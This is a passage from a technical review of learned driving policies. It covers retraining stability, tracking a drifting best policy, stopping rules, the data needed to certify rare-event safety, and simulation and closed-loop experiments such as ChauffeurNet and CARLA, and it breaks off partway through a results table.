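Suppose people leave 2 seconds between themselves and the car in front, and the first cloned policy does the same. Suppose also that once robotaxis are common, people get used to them and leave half a second plus half of whatever the robotaxis leave. New recordings then show a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the retrained policy copies it. With further rounds of retraining, the gap shrinks to 1.25 seconds, then 1.125, and approaches 1 second. Once people and the policy both leave 1 second, retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues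 call such a policy performatively stable.

The series settles because people change their gap by only half as much as the fleet does. The general condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of data can move for each unit of change in the policy. The curvature of the error function is γ, which Cheng and Boots call α, and β is now the limit on how fast the error's slope changes with either the policy or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable policy by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, because the error is a squared difference, so each retraining at least halves the distance. If people changed their gap by 1.2 seconds for every second the fleet changed its own, each retraining would make the next change 20 per cent larger.

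Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, retraining alternates forever. For a traffic version, suppose a fleet's software forecasts the probability that a shortcut will be jammed, and every car avoids the shortcut if the forecast is at least one half. A forecast of 1 keeps the shortcut clear, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. All the cars then take the shortcut and jam it, so retraining changes the forecast back to 1. The cars' reaction changes abruptly at one half, so no finite ε describes it, and no stable forecast exists.

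A stable policy isn't necessarily a good one. In the made-up case, the fleet ended up following twice as closely as people did before it arrived, even though its copying error fell to zero. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable policy is close to the best one if people react weakly enough. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that the stable policy can be much worse than the best one even when the reaction is simple. These results are compatible because the limit on the distance between the two policies grows with ε. The best policy here is the one with the lowest prediction error, which may have little to do with crashes.

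With finite data, the theorem is impractical for camera images. The number of examples it requires at each retraining grows like (1/(εd))^m, where d is the acceptable distance from the stable policy and m is the number of values in one example. ALVINN's tiny camera image had 960 values, so if εd is 0.1, the formula gives about 10^960 examples. Real training may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer will be enough.

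### Following a best policy that moves

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same policy would produce the same data whenever a developer deployed it. That rules out new roads, new weather and drivers whose reactions change with time. Results on dynamic regret allow such changes. After each retraining, they compare the policy with the best available policy for current conditions:

dynamic regret = sum over all rounds n of [fₙ(policy in round n) − lowest possible fₙ]

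where fₙ is the average error in the situations of round n. Static regret, the older measure, makes the comparison with a single policy that does best over all the rounds together. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, use a car to explain why the difference matters. Low static regret is compatible with a policy that follows lanes well and avoids collisions badly. They describe low dynamic regret as a much safer guarantee.

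Dynamic regret is a safer measure when conditions change over time, but fₙ is still an average over the drives in one round, so a policy with zero dynamic regret may handle rare emergencies badly.

No method can keep dynamic regret low in every changing world. Lee and colleagues give the example of a target that moves to a random point between −10 and 10 in each round, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from it. The comparison policy is always on the target, so its penalty is zero. A learner who has seen only past targets can do no better than guess 0, and its average penalty stays at 33 per round however many rounds it sees.

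Useful limits on regret therefore depend on the path variation V, the total distance that the best policy moves. Lee and colleagues cite Zinkevich's limit, which grows like √N × (1 + V) over N rounds. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, cite a better limit for strongly convex problems, which grows like 1 + V. Under this second limit, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero if the best policy moves a finite distance in total. If the best policy moves equally far every month, V grows in proportion to the number of months, and the average regret may never shrink.

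Cutler and colleagues also limit the distance between the current policy and the current best one, which matters more to a passenger than a sum over past rounds. Their method updates the policy in small steps. Once the effect of the starting point has died away, the expected squared distance is at most a constant times

ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

where η is the step size, σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, Δ is how far the best policy typically moves between updates, and μ is the curvature of the error. Large steps make the policy follow the noise, and small steps leave it behind the moving target. No choice of step size makes both terms vanish. With the best choice, when the drift is slow compared with the noise, the world has to change eight times more slowly to halve the distance.

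An expected value describes many runs of the same process, but a fleet goes through its road works and updates only once. Cutler and colleagues therefore prove a version that holds for a single run with probability at least 1 − δ. Reducing δ from one in 20 to one in a million raises the limit on the squared distance less than fivefold. This probabilistic guarantee assumes that very large jumps in the best policy are extremely rare.

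These results extend to data that shifts both over time and in response to the policy. Retraining then aims for a moving version of the stable policy that Perdomo and colleagues describe. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) develop a framework for such data and characterise when repeated retraining keeps up with the shifts. Of these settings, this is the closest to a real fleet, which meets new road layouts and changing habits at the same time.

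### A constant lag and a sudden jump

In a toy example, the best policy moves one unit in the same direction between monthly retrainings, and keeping up can mean that each retraining halves the distance to it. Lee and colleagues prove this kind of halving for an algorithm that makes several small updates per round, again for strongly convex errors.

If the best policy moves 1 unit each month and monthly retraining halves the error, a policy that starts out perfect will never match the best policy again, however long the developer keeps retraining it. The error is 1 unit just before the first retraining and 0.5 just after it. A month later it has risen to 1.5, and retraining cuts it to 0.75. The month after that, it rises to 1.75 and falls to 0.875. The errors approach 2 units just before each retraining and 1 unit just after it, because half of 2 is 1 and the next month's movement adds 1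 again.

A constant lag might be acceptable if 2 units meant a few centimetres of lane position. Suppose that one night's software update moves the best policy 20 units instead of the usual 1.

| Retraining after the jump | Error just before | Error just after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 3.19 | 1.59 |

If the car is dangerous whenever the error exceeds 5 units, it is dangerous from the night of the update until the third retraining. Yet over ten years of monthly retraining, the single jump raises the average error just before retraining only from 2 units to about 2.3, so an average-case claim could easily still hold.

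A worst-case guarantee on the lag requires assuming that no move exceeds some limit, J. In this example, the error then never exceeds 2J. But if J has to be 20 units to allow for updates, the guarantee permits an error of up to 40 units. This error is the distance between two policies, so limiting it doesn't guarantee a safe distance between a car and a pedestrian.

*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) tests a jump of this kind. The policies learned by reinforcement learning, which uses a score for good driving instead of a demonstrator to copy. Partway through, the researchers added a fixed offset to the steering, about 11 degrees in a simulated race and 6 degrees in a real-world line-following test. In the real-world test, the score fell and then returned to roughly its earlier level. The simulated results were less consistent. One network's average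 score fell from 181 to −290 and recovered only to −116, while another's fell from −230 to −423 and then rose to 143, with a spread of about 500 either way. Even if its score recovered, a car on a public road would be relearning around other people.

Retraining a driving policy for new conditions can also make it worse in the old ones, which is a problem because a car adapted to snow must still drive on dry roads. In *LoRD*, Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024) adapted policies to new operating conditions and measured how much performance they lost in the old ones. Their methods reduced this loss by up to 23 per cent compared with standard retraining on the new data, and improved the closed-loop score in new conditions by about 10 per cent.

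### A policy that can stop

A policy that has to act in every situation will sometimes act where the recordings it learned from give no guidance. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) allow the policy to stop instead. Their theorem does not assume any limit on how much the dynamics have changed.

The method needs two sets of recorded drives by the same driver. The first set comes from the training environment and includes the driver's steering and pedal inputs. The second comes from the new environment and doesn't need those inputs, so dashcam footage from a new city would do, to use the paper's example. The method can't be used until the driver has driven in the new environment.

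For a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Keep every policy in the class that reproduces all the driver's recorded actions.
2. Choose any one of them to drive.
3. Use the footage from the new environment to select a small group of the others as validators.
4. Drive for as long as every validator agrees with the chosen action, and stop at the first disagreement.

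The driver's own policy is among those that survive step 1, if the class contains it. The footage shows no actions, so the algorithm cannot identify which surviving policy is the driver's. It therefore has to choose validators that will probably object before the car does something the driver would not have done.

A small group of validators is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose we draw K validators and one challenger at random in the same way. On any drive, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the challenger disagrees before every validator with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, that is at most one drive in 100. A theorem from game theory then shows that some way of drawing validators achieves the same bound against every possible challenger, including the driver's own policy. The size of the group does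 not depend on the horizon or on the number of policies in the class.

The result guarantees that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the driver's over the same stretch. For a class of a million policies, a confidence of 95 per cent and a total cost of at most 1 per drive, where 1 stands for a crash, the formulas give limits based on 5.8 million recorded drives of each kind. The policy stops in at most 0.7 per cent of drives in the old conditions, and in the new ones there are at most about three extra crashes per 100 drives before stopping. When the dynamics stayed the same, Foster and colleagues' theorem gave a limit of one extra crash per 100 drives from 14,000 recordings. Making the new limits ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data.

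Human drivers vary, so Goel and colleagues also analyse a version that adds up small disagreements and stops when the total passes a threshold. Halving the limits in that version can take 32 times as many drives with recorded actions. They prove that any method that drives with a policy from the class needs at least eight times as many.

If no policy in the class matches the driver exactly, the limits include a term that more data cannot remove. This term is roughly the square root of the probability that the best available policy acts differently from the driver at some point in a drive. If that probability is one in 100, the term is about one in ten.

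The main version of the theorem assumes that the driver would respond to the same sensor readings in the same way in both environments. This assumption is reasonable for a new road layout but fails when a camera is moved, because the same image then calls for a different action. Goel and colleagues also allow for different drivers in the two environments, but the square-root term then depends on how well a single policy can match both drivers, and that match may be poor after a camera move. Overnight road works cause a more basic problem, because nobody has yet recorded footage of them.

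### The price of stopping

The guarantee sets no general limit on how often the policy stops in the new environment. A car that never leaves the kerb in a new city has no chance to drive badly before stopping, so it fully satisfies the half of the guarantee that covers driving before a stop. Goel and colleagues can limit the stopping rate only if the driver's journeys look similar in the two environments. If the images from those journeys have nothing in common across the two environments, the limit exceeds 100 per cent.

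Their experiment used LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft lands using thrusters. The policy learned from 30 landings recorded without wind. The researchers then added wind and supplied 30 landings without recorded actions. They ran 20 trials with three validators, which they chose by a simpler method than the one in the theorem. At a suitable threshold, the policy almost never stopped in still air and stopped much more often in wind. This shows that the idea can work on a small problem, but the experiment did not test what happens to a vehicle after it stops in traffic.

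The main guarantee does not cover that either, because it ignores any harm after the stop. Goel and colleagues describe a car trained on dry roads that encounters a blizzard and "safely pulls over". But pulling over takes several seconds of steering and braking in the conditions that the validators have just flagged as unfamiliar.

On a motorway at 70 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes about 5 seconds and 82 metres to stop. It is then stationary in a lane of fast traffic. If a lorry hits it from behind, the crash adds nothing to the cost in the theorem.

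Another version of the guarantee measures harm over the whole drive and assumes that the expert takes over the moment the policy stops. It limits the expected harm from handing over the car in a situation that the expert cannot rescue. The assumption is hard to meet at motorway speed. If a person needs five seconds to look up and understand the road, the car travels 156 metres with neither the policy nor the expert in control. At ten decisions a second, that is 50 decisions. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no expert on board to take over.

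Stopping on a motorway is therefore unsafe unless the car has some other way to reach a safe place, and there must be separate evidence that this fallback works in unfamiliar conditions. On a residential street at 17 miles per hour, a car braking at the same rate stops in less than 5 metres, and a stationary car is a much smaller hazard there.

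## What driving datasets can say about rare events

A car that brakes to a stop in its lane depends on the lorry driver behind it to slow down. To put an upper limit on the probability of a crash, a developer has to know how often lorry drivers don't. The obvious evidence is recordings of ordinary traffic, but these show what people usually do, and a guarantee depends on the tail of the distribution, the small fraction of cases in which somebody does something very unusual.

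### A violation every three hours

Planning software often forecasts the path of each nearby car and adds a margin wide enough to contain the car's real path with a stated probability. If the autonomous vehicle stays outside every margin, it can collide only when another car leaves its own margin, so a crash is at most as likely as such a violation. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) reviewed methods of this kind in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. The lowest violation probability they found in published work was 0.001.

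A one-in-1,000 chance of violation in every ten seconds of driving means a violation about every 10,000 seconds, or roughly three hours. Cheng and colleagues put the equivalent figure for human drivers below one in 10 million and argue that autonomous vehicles need one in 100 million, or a violation about every 278,000 hours. Many violations would be harmless, because a car that leaves its margin may still not hit anything, but the guarantee no longer applies once the car has left that margin.

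### Testing forecasts on German motorways

Cheng and colleagues used a public dataset called highD to find out whether recordings can support such a low figure. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018, *The highD Dataset*) made it by filming stretches of motorway near Cologne, each about 420 metres long, from a drone hovering beside the road. The 16.5 hours of recordings show 110,000 vehicles, which drove a total of 45,000 kilometres.

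Cheng and colleagues extracted ten-second trajectories and split them into training and test sets. For each test trajectory, they searched the training set for equivalent scenarios, in which the car stayed within two feet of the test car's path for the first two seconds and the surrounding cars had similar positions and speeds. They fitted a model of the next eight seconds to these matches, then checked whether the test car stayed inside the model's margin.

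They deliberately made the test easy, so a model that failed it would probably do worse in real use. They told each model which lane the car was heading for, which a real vehicle would have to guess. They counted only violations within two seconds, reasoning that a planner would have updated its forecast by then. They also ignored any error from unfamiliar roads or situations.

The most common models assume that deviations from the expected path follow a bell curve (Gaussian distribution). These models were roughly accurate for violation probabilities of 0.01 or more, but highly inaccurate for smaller ones. Combining up to four bell curves did not help with rare events. The margins were also hard to use because, at five standard deviations (nominally less than one violation in a million), they extended into the neighbouring lanes and left no room for cars to drive side by side.

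More data cannot correct a fitted curve that has the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues showed this by fitting a plain bell curve to 10,000 artificial points drawn from a bell curve with uneven noise added. At low probabilities, violations were about ten times as common as the fitted curve predicted, and extra training data made no difference.

Quantile regression makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. For a violation probability of 0.01, it looks for the smallest tube that contains 99 per cent of the matching trajectories. This worked better than assuming a bell curve for probabilities above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because so few recorded trajectories lay outside the tube that its edge was hard to place.

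More data did help here, but Cheng and colleagues needed about ten times as many trajectories to get an accurate tube for a probability ten times lower. The relationship was very close to linear on different sections of motorway. Extending it to a probability of one in 100 million implies trillions of kilometres of recordings. For comparison, all the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The exact figure is a long extrapolation, because even one trillion kilometres is 22 million times the distance in highD, but learning theory gives a reason to expect the same trend.

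### Why a tenth of the risk takes ten times the data

The reason is a theorem by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. Suppose a learner has to sort traffic situations into those where the car ahead will swerve and those where it won't, using one of a set of candidate rules. The VC dimension of the set, D, is the largest number of situations that its rules can sort in every possible way. A more flexible set has a larger D. To keep the probability of a wrong answer below p, whatever the distribution of situations, the learner needs at least

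(D − 1) / (32p)

examples. The proof constructs a world with one very common situation and D − 1 rare ones, which share a total probability of 8p. With fewer examples than the formula requires, the learner usually encounters less than half of the rare situations. It can only guess the rest, and on average it gets half of those wrong. That is at least a quarter of the rare situations, with a total probability of 2p, or twice the permitted error.

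If D is 1,001 and p is one in 100 million, the formula gives 3.1 billion examples. At ten seconds each, they would last 8.7 million hours.

The full bound also has a term that depends on the permitted chance that learning fails altogether. Cheng and colleagues use the same symbol for this chance and for p, although a developer could choose them separately. If the chance of failure is fixed at 1 per cent, both terms grow in proportion to 1/p, which is consistent with the motorway data.

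The theorem covers only learners that must succeed for every possible distribution, so it does not support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that no other method can scale better. A method that assumes some connection between common and rare behaviour may need much less data, but its guarantee depends on that assumption. A network may also do better than the theorem can guarantee, as with the earlier sample-size bounds. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

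Redundancy does not solve the problem either. If a camera system and a laser system each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million times. But two forecasts of a driver who swerves without warning are likely to fail together. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest combining learned forecasts with explicit contracts about how road users may behave, which belong to formal proof.

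### What the recordings leave out

Crashes are almost absent from public driving data. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) lists six open datasets recorded from vehicles, with about 5,900 hours in total. US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to a figure cited in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). At that rate and an average of 31 miles per hour, the recording vehicles would be expected to have about 0.35 crashes in total. The cameras also film other people's crashes, but those are rare too. Because crashes are so rare in recordings such as the Waymo Open Dataset, the experiments in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) use simulated vehicles instead.

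Near misses are more common than crashes, and they matter for training because they show how a driver avoided a crash. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that training needs both, since crashes alone don't show successful escapes. But careful drivers seldom get into near misses, so their recordings lack emergency responses, just as ALVINN's recordings lacked examples of steering back from the edge of the road.

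Datasets also have gaps because of when and whom researchers choose to record. Krajewski and colleagues flew their drone only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so highD has no night driving or heavy rain. They recorded each vehicle for a median of 13.6 seconds, too short to tell whether its driver was drunk or falling asleep. Volunteers in instrumented cars, unlike drivers filmed from the air, know they are being recorded and may drive more carefully. They may also differ from the general population.

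Developers can look for rare events more selectively. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what the human driver does with what the software would have done and picks out disagreements. They note that the published literature contains no details about it. Such a search would find more unusual moments, but it would miss dangerous ones where the software and the driver make the same mistake.

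### Bad driving and bad measurements

Recorded drivers also break traffic rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translated German traffic law into logical formulas and checked recordings of merging traffic against them. In the German recordings, drivers followed the car in front too closely about 8 per cent of the time. In both the German and Chinese recordings, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. These violations are common enough for a cloned policy to learn them.

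The extreme values in these datasets are often measurement errors, so a developer who tried to filter out the worst driving could end up removing errors instead. Kurenkov and colleagues found speeds of almost 100 metres per second (about 220 miles per hour) in the Lyft dataset. In the training part of Argoverse 2, 11.66 per cent of tracked road users exceeded an acceleration or braking limit of 6 metres per second squared, compared with 0.00 per cent in DeepUrban, a dataset filmed from drones. City drivers are unlikely to differ that much, so measurement error probably explains much of the gap. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found perception errors among the worst apparent violations of the safe-distance rule in Waymo's motion data.

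Tracking errors make it hard to estimate how often rare events occur. If the tracking software records one false violent swerve per million trajectories, and real ones occur once per 100 million, the dataset will contain about a hundred false swerves for every real one. A filter strict enough to remove the false swerves may also remove the real one.

### Conformal prediction and its sample size

Developers can use conformal prediction to set a margin without assuming any shape for the distribution. They test a trained forecasting network on calibration drives, which are recorded drives not used to train it. For each drive, they note the largest error, such as the greatest distance between any pedestrian's actual and predicted positions.

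Suppose that the largest error in 99 calibration drives is 1.8 metres. If the next drive is of the same kind, each of the 100 drives is equally likely to contain the largest error, so the chance that the next drive's error exceeds 1.8 metres is one in 100. More generally, as *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains, a new value is no larger than the k-th smallest of n earlier values with probability k/(n + 1). This holds for any n, and even for a network that predicts badly, although the margin is then wider.

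The smallest risk that n drives can support is 1/(n + 1). Below that level the margin becomes infinite, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. Supporting a risk of one in 100 million per ten seconds therefore requires about 100 million ten-second recordings. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (2025) proves that if the developer instead tests whether the vehicle itself stays safe, k failures in N runs support a risk of (k + 1)/(N + 1). A single failure therefore doubles the number of runs needed to support the same risk.

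At the speeds in highD, 100 million recordings would cover about 30 million kilometres, which is achievable. Krajewski and colleagues mention a European project, euroFOT, that had collected more than 35 million kilometres of driving by 2012, although the data are not freely available. The distance is far below the trillions of kilometres in the motorway study, probably because Cheng and colleagues wanted an accurate margin for each kind of situation, whereas a conformal margin has to hold only on average over all of them.

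A forecast can meet a limit on its overall failure rate and still fail every time in situations that are rare enough, such as a driver coming the wrong way. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) acknowledges that its conformal guarantee does not cover individual scenes. Pasche and colleagues note that a guarantee for every situation is generally impossible without further assumptions.

Even the average risk is uncertain. With the minimum number of recordings, a formula from Pasche and colleagues implies a 37 per cent chance that the true risk is above one in 100 million. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300 million recordings. With the minimum number, the margin also has to equal the largest error in the collection, so one car wrongly recorded at 100 metres per second could make the margin too wide to drive with.

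The argument about equal chances requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Ten-second periods from the same drive share a driver and weather, so they are not exchangeable. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore treats a whole driving session as one unit. Using hour-long sessions takes about the same total recording time as using ten-second periods, because the permitted risk per session is 360 times higher.

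New software can also break exchangeability. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires the calibration runs and future runs to come from the same closed-loop process. If an update makes a car pass pedestrians more closely, they may react differently, and recordings from before the update no longer support the guarantee. Collecting another 278,000 hours within a month would take almost 400 cars driving day and night.

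### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory needs less data because it assumes that near misses and crashes follow one pattern. Analysts often measure near misses by time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if they carried on as they were. A crash has a time of zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the shortest times and extends it to zero. The estimated probability of a crash per encounter is

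P(near miss) × (1 + ξh/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where h is the time that defines a near miss, σ describes how quickly near misses thin out as they get closer, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. As an illustration, suppose that one encounter in 1,000 has a time to collision under 2 seconds, and that σ is 0.2 seconds.

| Tail shape ξ | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Zero |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | One in 22 million encounters |
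| 0.1 | One in 1 million encounters |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to tell these three rows apart. With 10,000 near misses, it falls to about 0.01, and values of ξ two standard errors above and below zero give crash rates that differ by a factor of about eight. Collecting 10,000 near misses would take 10 million encounters, which would probably include no crashes. The method therefore needs much less data than waiting for crashes, if the curve is right.

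Estimating crash rates from near misses is most plausible for crashes in which an attentive driver brakes slightly too late, because near misses come from drivers who braked just in time. A driver who is asleep doesn't brake at all, so even many near misses between attentive drivers may be little help in estimating how often that happens.

Estimates of how often road users come close to colliding are uncertain. In the training data that Kurenkov and colleagues examined, 0.42 per cent of road users in Argoverse 2 had a time to collision under 2 seconds, compared with 0.05 per cent in Lyft. Some of that difference may be real, but some may come from tracking errors.

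In work on flood forecasting, Pasche and colleagues combine extreme-value theory with conformal prediction to obtain a finite margin for risks below the 1/(n + 1) limit. The fitted curve gives the right margin only in the limit of unlimited data and can otherwise set it too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the margin. If a total risk of one in 100 million is split equally between the margin and the interval, the interval may be wrong only once in 200 million times, which would be very hard to check.

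Data from autonomous fleets have made extreme-value estimates possible across whole road networks. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews two studies by Anis and colleagues, who calculated times to collision from the vehicles' own sensor data. The 2025 study estimated crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The 2026 study added near misses with roadside infrastructure. According to the review, the result is a statistical estimate of crash risk, not a constraint for a vehicle's controller.

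Such estimates could support an average-case claim about a road long before enough crashes have happened there to count. They do not overturn Cheng and colleagues' conclusion, because a planner still needs a margin for the particular car beside it, and the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

### Making danger common in simulation

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the dataset contains them, because training averages over many examples. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. If only one example in a million is safety-critical and the others add only random noise, the noise can hide the useful signal. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that ignoring the ordinary examples reduces the variance of the average by a factor of a million. The theorem fits behaviour cloning less well than it fits a network that learns only about danger, because ordinary examples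 teach a cloned policy to stay in its lane.

Feng and colleagues used this idea to train simulated drivers that test an autonomous vehicle. These drivers usually behave like the people in the recordings, but at selected moments one of them cuts in or brakes dangerously. Importance sampling then corrects for the extra danger. If real drivers would cut in at some moment with probability one in 10,000 and the simulated driver does so with probability one in 10, any crash that follows counts as one thousandth of a crash.

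In ordinary simulated traffic on a two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests of 400 metres each. Estimating that rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests, enough for about 30 crashes. With the dangerous drivers, crashes were about 20,000 times as common, and the same precision took 91,000 tests. The number of tests fell by a factor of only 2,100 because some crashes had much more weight in the estimate than others, which made it noisier.

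The researchers also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while its software responded to simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while the ordinary method needs more than 20 million on each.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result from the ordinary simulation. That simulation is a model built from recordings. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, each resulting crash gets a tenth of the weight it should. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where the distances between simulated vehicles differ from those between real ones, so the simulation underestimates the crash rate.

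Accelerated testing reduces the number of tests needed to measure how a vehicle performs in the modelled traffic, but not the amount of data needed to model rare human behaviour correctly. If wrong-way drivers have a probability of zero in the model, crashes with them add nothing to the estimated crash risk, however often the simulator includes them. The model also covers mainly moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and leaves out conditions such as the weather.

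## Controlled driving experiments

Theorems about compounding error do not establish how an ordinary learned driving policy behaves on an ordinary street. Researchers can test this by letting the policy control a car, usually a simulated one, and counting its failures.

### Sixty days of recordings were not enough

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images. The drawing showed the lanes, the traffic lights, the planned route and a box for each road user. Other software made the drawing and turned the network's planned path into steering and braking, so the network only had to learn to plan the path.

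Plain behaviour cloning still failed to steer a simulated vehicle past a car parked at the side of a narrow street, although there was room to do so. The vehicle sometimes stopped permanently behind the parked car and sometimes hit it.

The remedy resembled ALVINN's shifted images. Software moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of these altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, which the recorded drivers never did, so the researchers added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. They also removed the part of the training error that rewards copying from a random half of the examples, to give the penalties more influence.

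Each test had 20 variations. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a curve, the cloned policy never recovered and the final policy always did. Near a parked car, the cloned policy collided in about half the runs and the final policy in 10 per cent, though in some runs the car started too fast to get round. Behind a slow car, the final policy grazed the left edge of the road in two runs because it attempted to pass too aggressively.

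On 10,000 recorded examples, however, the cloned policy's paths were closer to the human driver's than the final policy's were. A developer who compared the two by copying error alone would have chosen the cloned policy, which crashed more. Bansal and colleagues also drove a real car with the final policy, but judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### When extra information makes driving worse

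ChauffeurNet's input included the car's own recent path. In the recordings, people slow down before they reach a stop sign, so a network can learn to stop only when the path shows that the car is already slowing, instead of responding to the sign. When the network is in control, nothing starts the slowing, and the car drives past the sign. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples so that the network would have to rely on other cues.

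*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the general problem with the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is covered, the network has to predict braking from its cause, the pedestrian in the road.

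"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also reports results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a cloned policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out human actions (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

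The policy with more information predicted the human driver's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.7 around the average of 6.5, so they are weak evidence on their own. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler tasks when they added the previous action to the policy's input.

Their solution is to train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then experiment with different subsets, either by letting the policy drive or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. The experiment is needed because recordings alone generally can't show which inputs caused the driver's actions, just as ALVINN's recordings could not show that the ditch was irrelevant. *ChauffeurNet* includes a similar check. The researchers ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign in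 the drawing, and the final policy responded correctly every time.

*GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem and uses recordings of where people look to direct the network's attention.

### Training the same network twice

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) tested behavior cloning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The cloned driver was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so careless demonstrations cannot explain the failures of the system trained on them. A trip succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

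| Streets | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% |
| Regular traffic | 83% | 56% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 24% |

Other road users worsened the results more than the change of town did. Training on more recordings often did not improve the results, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, all from one small town with 2.9 kilometres of road, and in most conditions 10 hours gave the best result.

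One cause was the "inertia problem". A car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still from one recorded moment to the next, so the network learns not to press the accelerator when the speed is zero. The car then stops and never moves off. The share of trips that failed this way grew with the amount of data, probably because the extra hours contained many more waits and few new situations. Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

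Training also starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in this randomness. One ran into other vehicles more often, and the other stopped so readily in harmless situations that more of its trips ran out of time. They report that the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42 per cent across twelve trainings. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced this variation only to 38 per cent.

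This directly tests whether training on the same data always produces the same driving behavior, and in this case it did not. If a car drives differently after a monthly retraining, the cause may be the new recordings or a different shuffle of the old ones.

### Adding a penalty for crashing

The towns in CARLA are tiny, so the next experiment is a fairer test of imitation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) uses more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The researchers ranked the segments by risk, using a separate network that predicts whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment again. They then had each policy drive in simulation while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A segment counted as a failure if the car touched anything or left the road.

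The experiments compared cloning with three other kinds of training. Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator during training and teaches it to visit the same situations as the human drivers. Reinforcement learning used a score that penalised getting too close to other vehicles or the road edge. The fourth method combined cloning with that score. The table gives the percentage of segments in which each policy failed after training on the riskiest tenth of the data. The last column gives the distance each policy covered relative to the human driver.

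| Training | Riskiest 1% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% | General test set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
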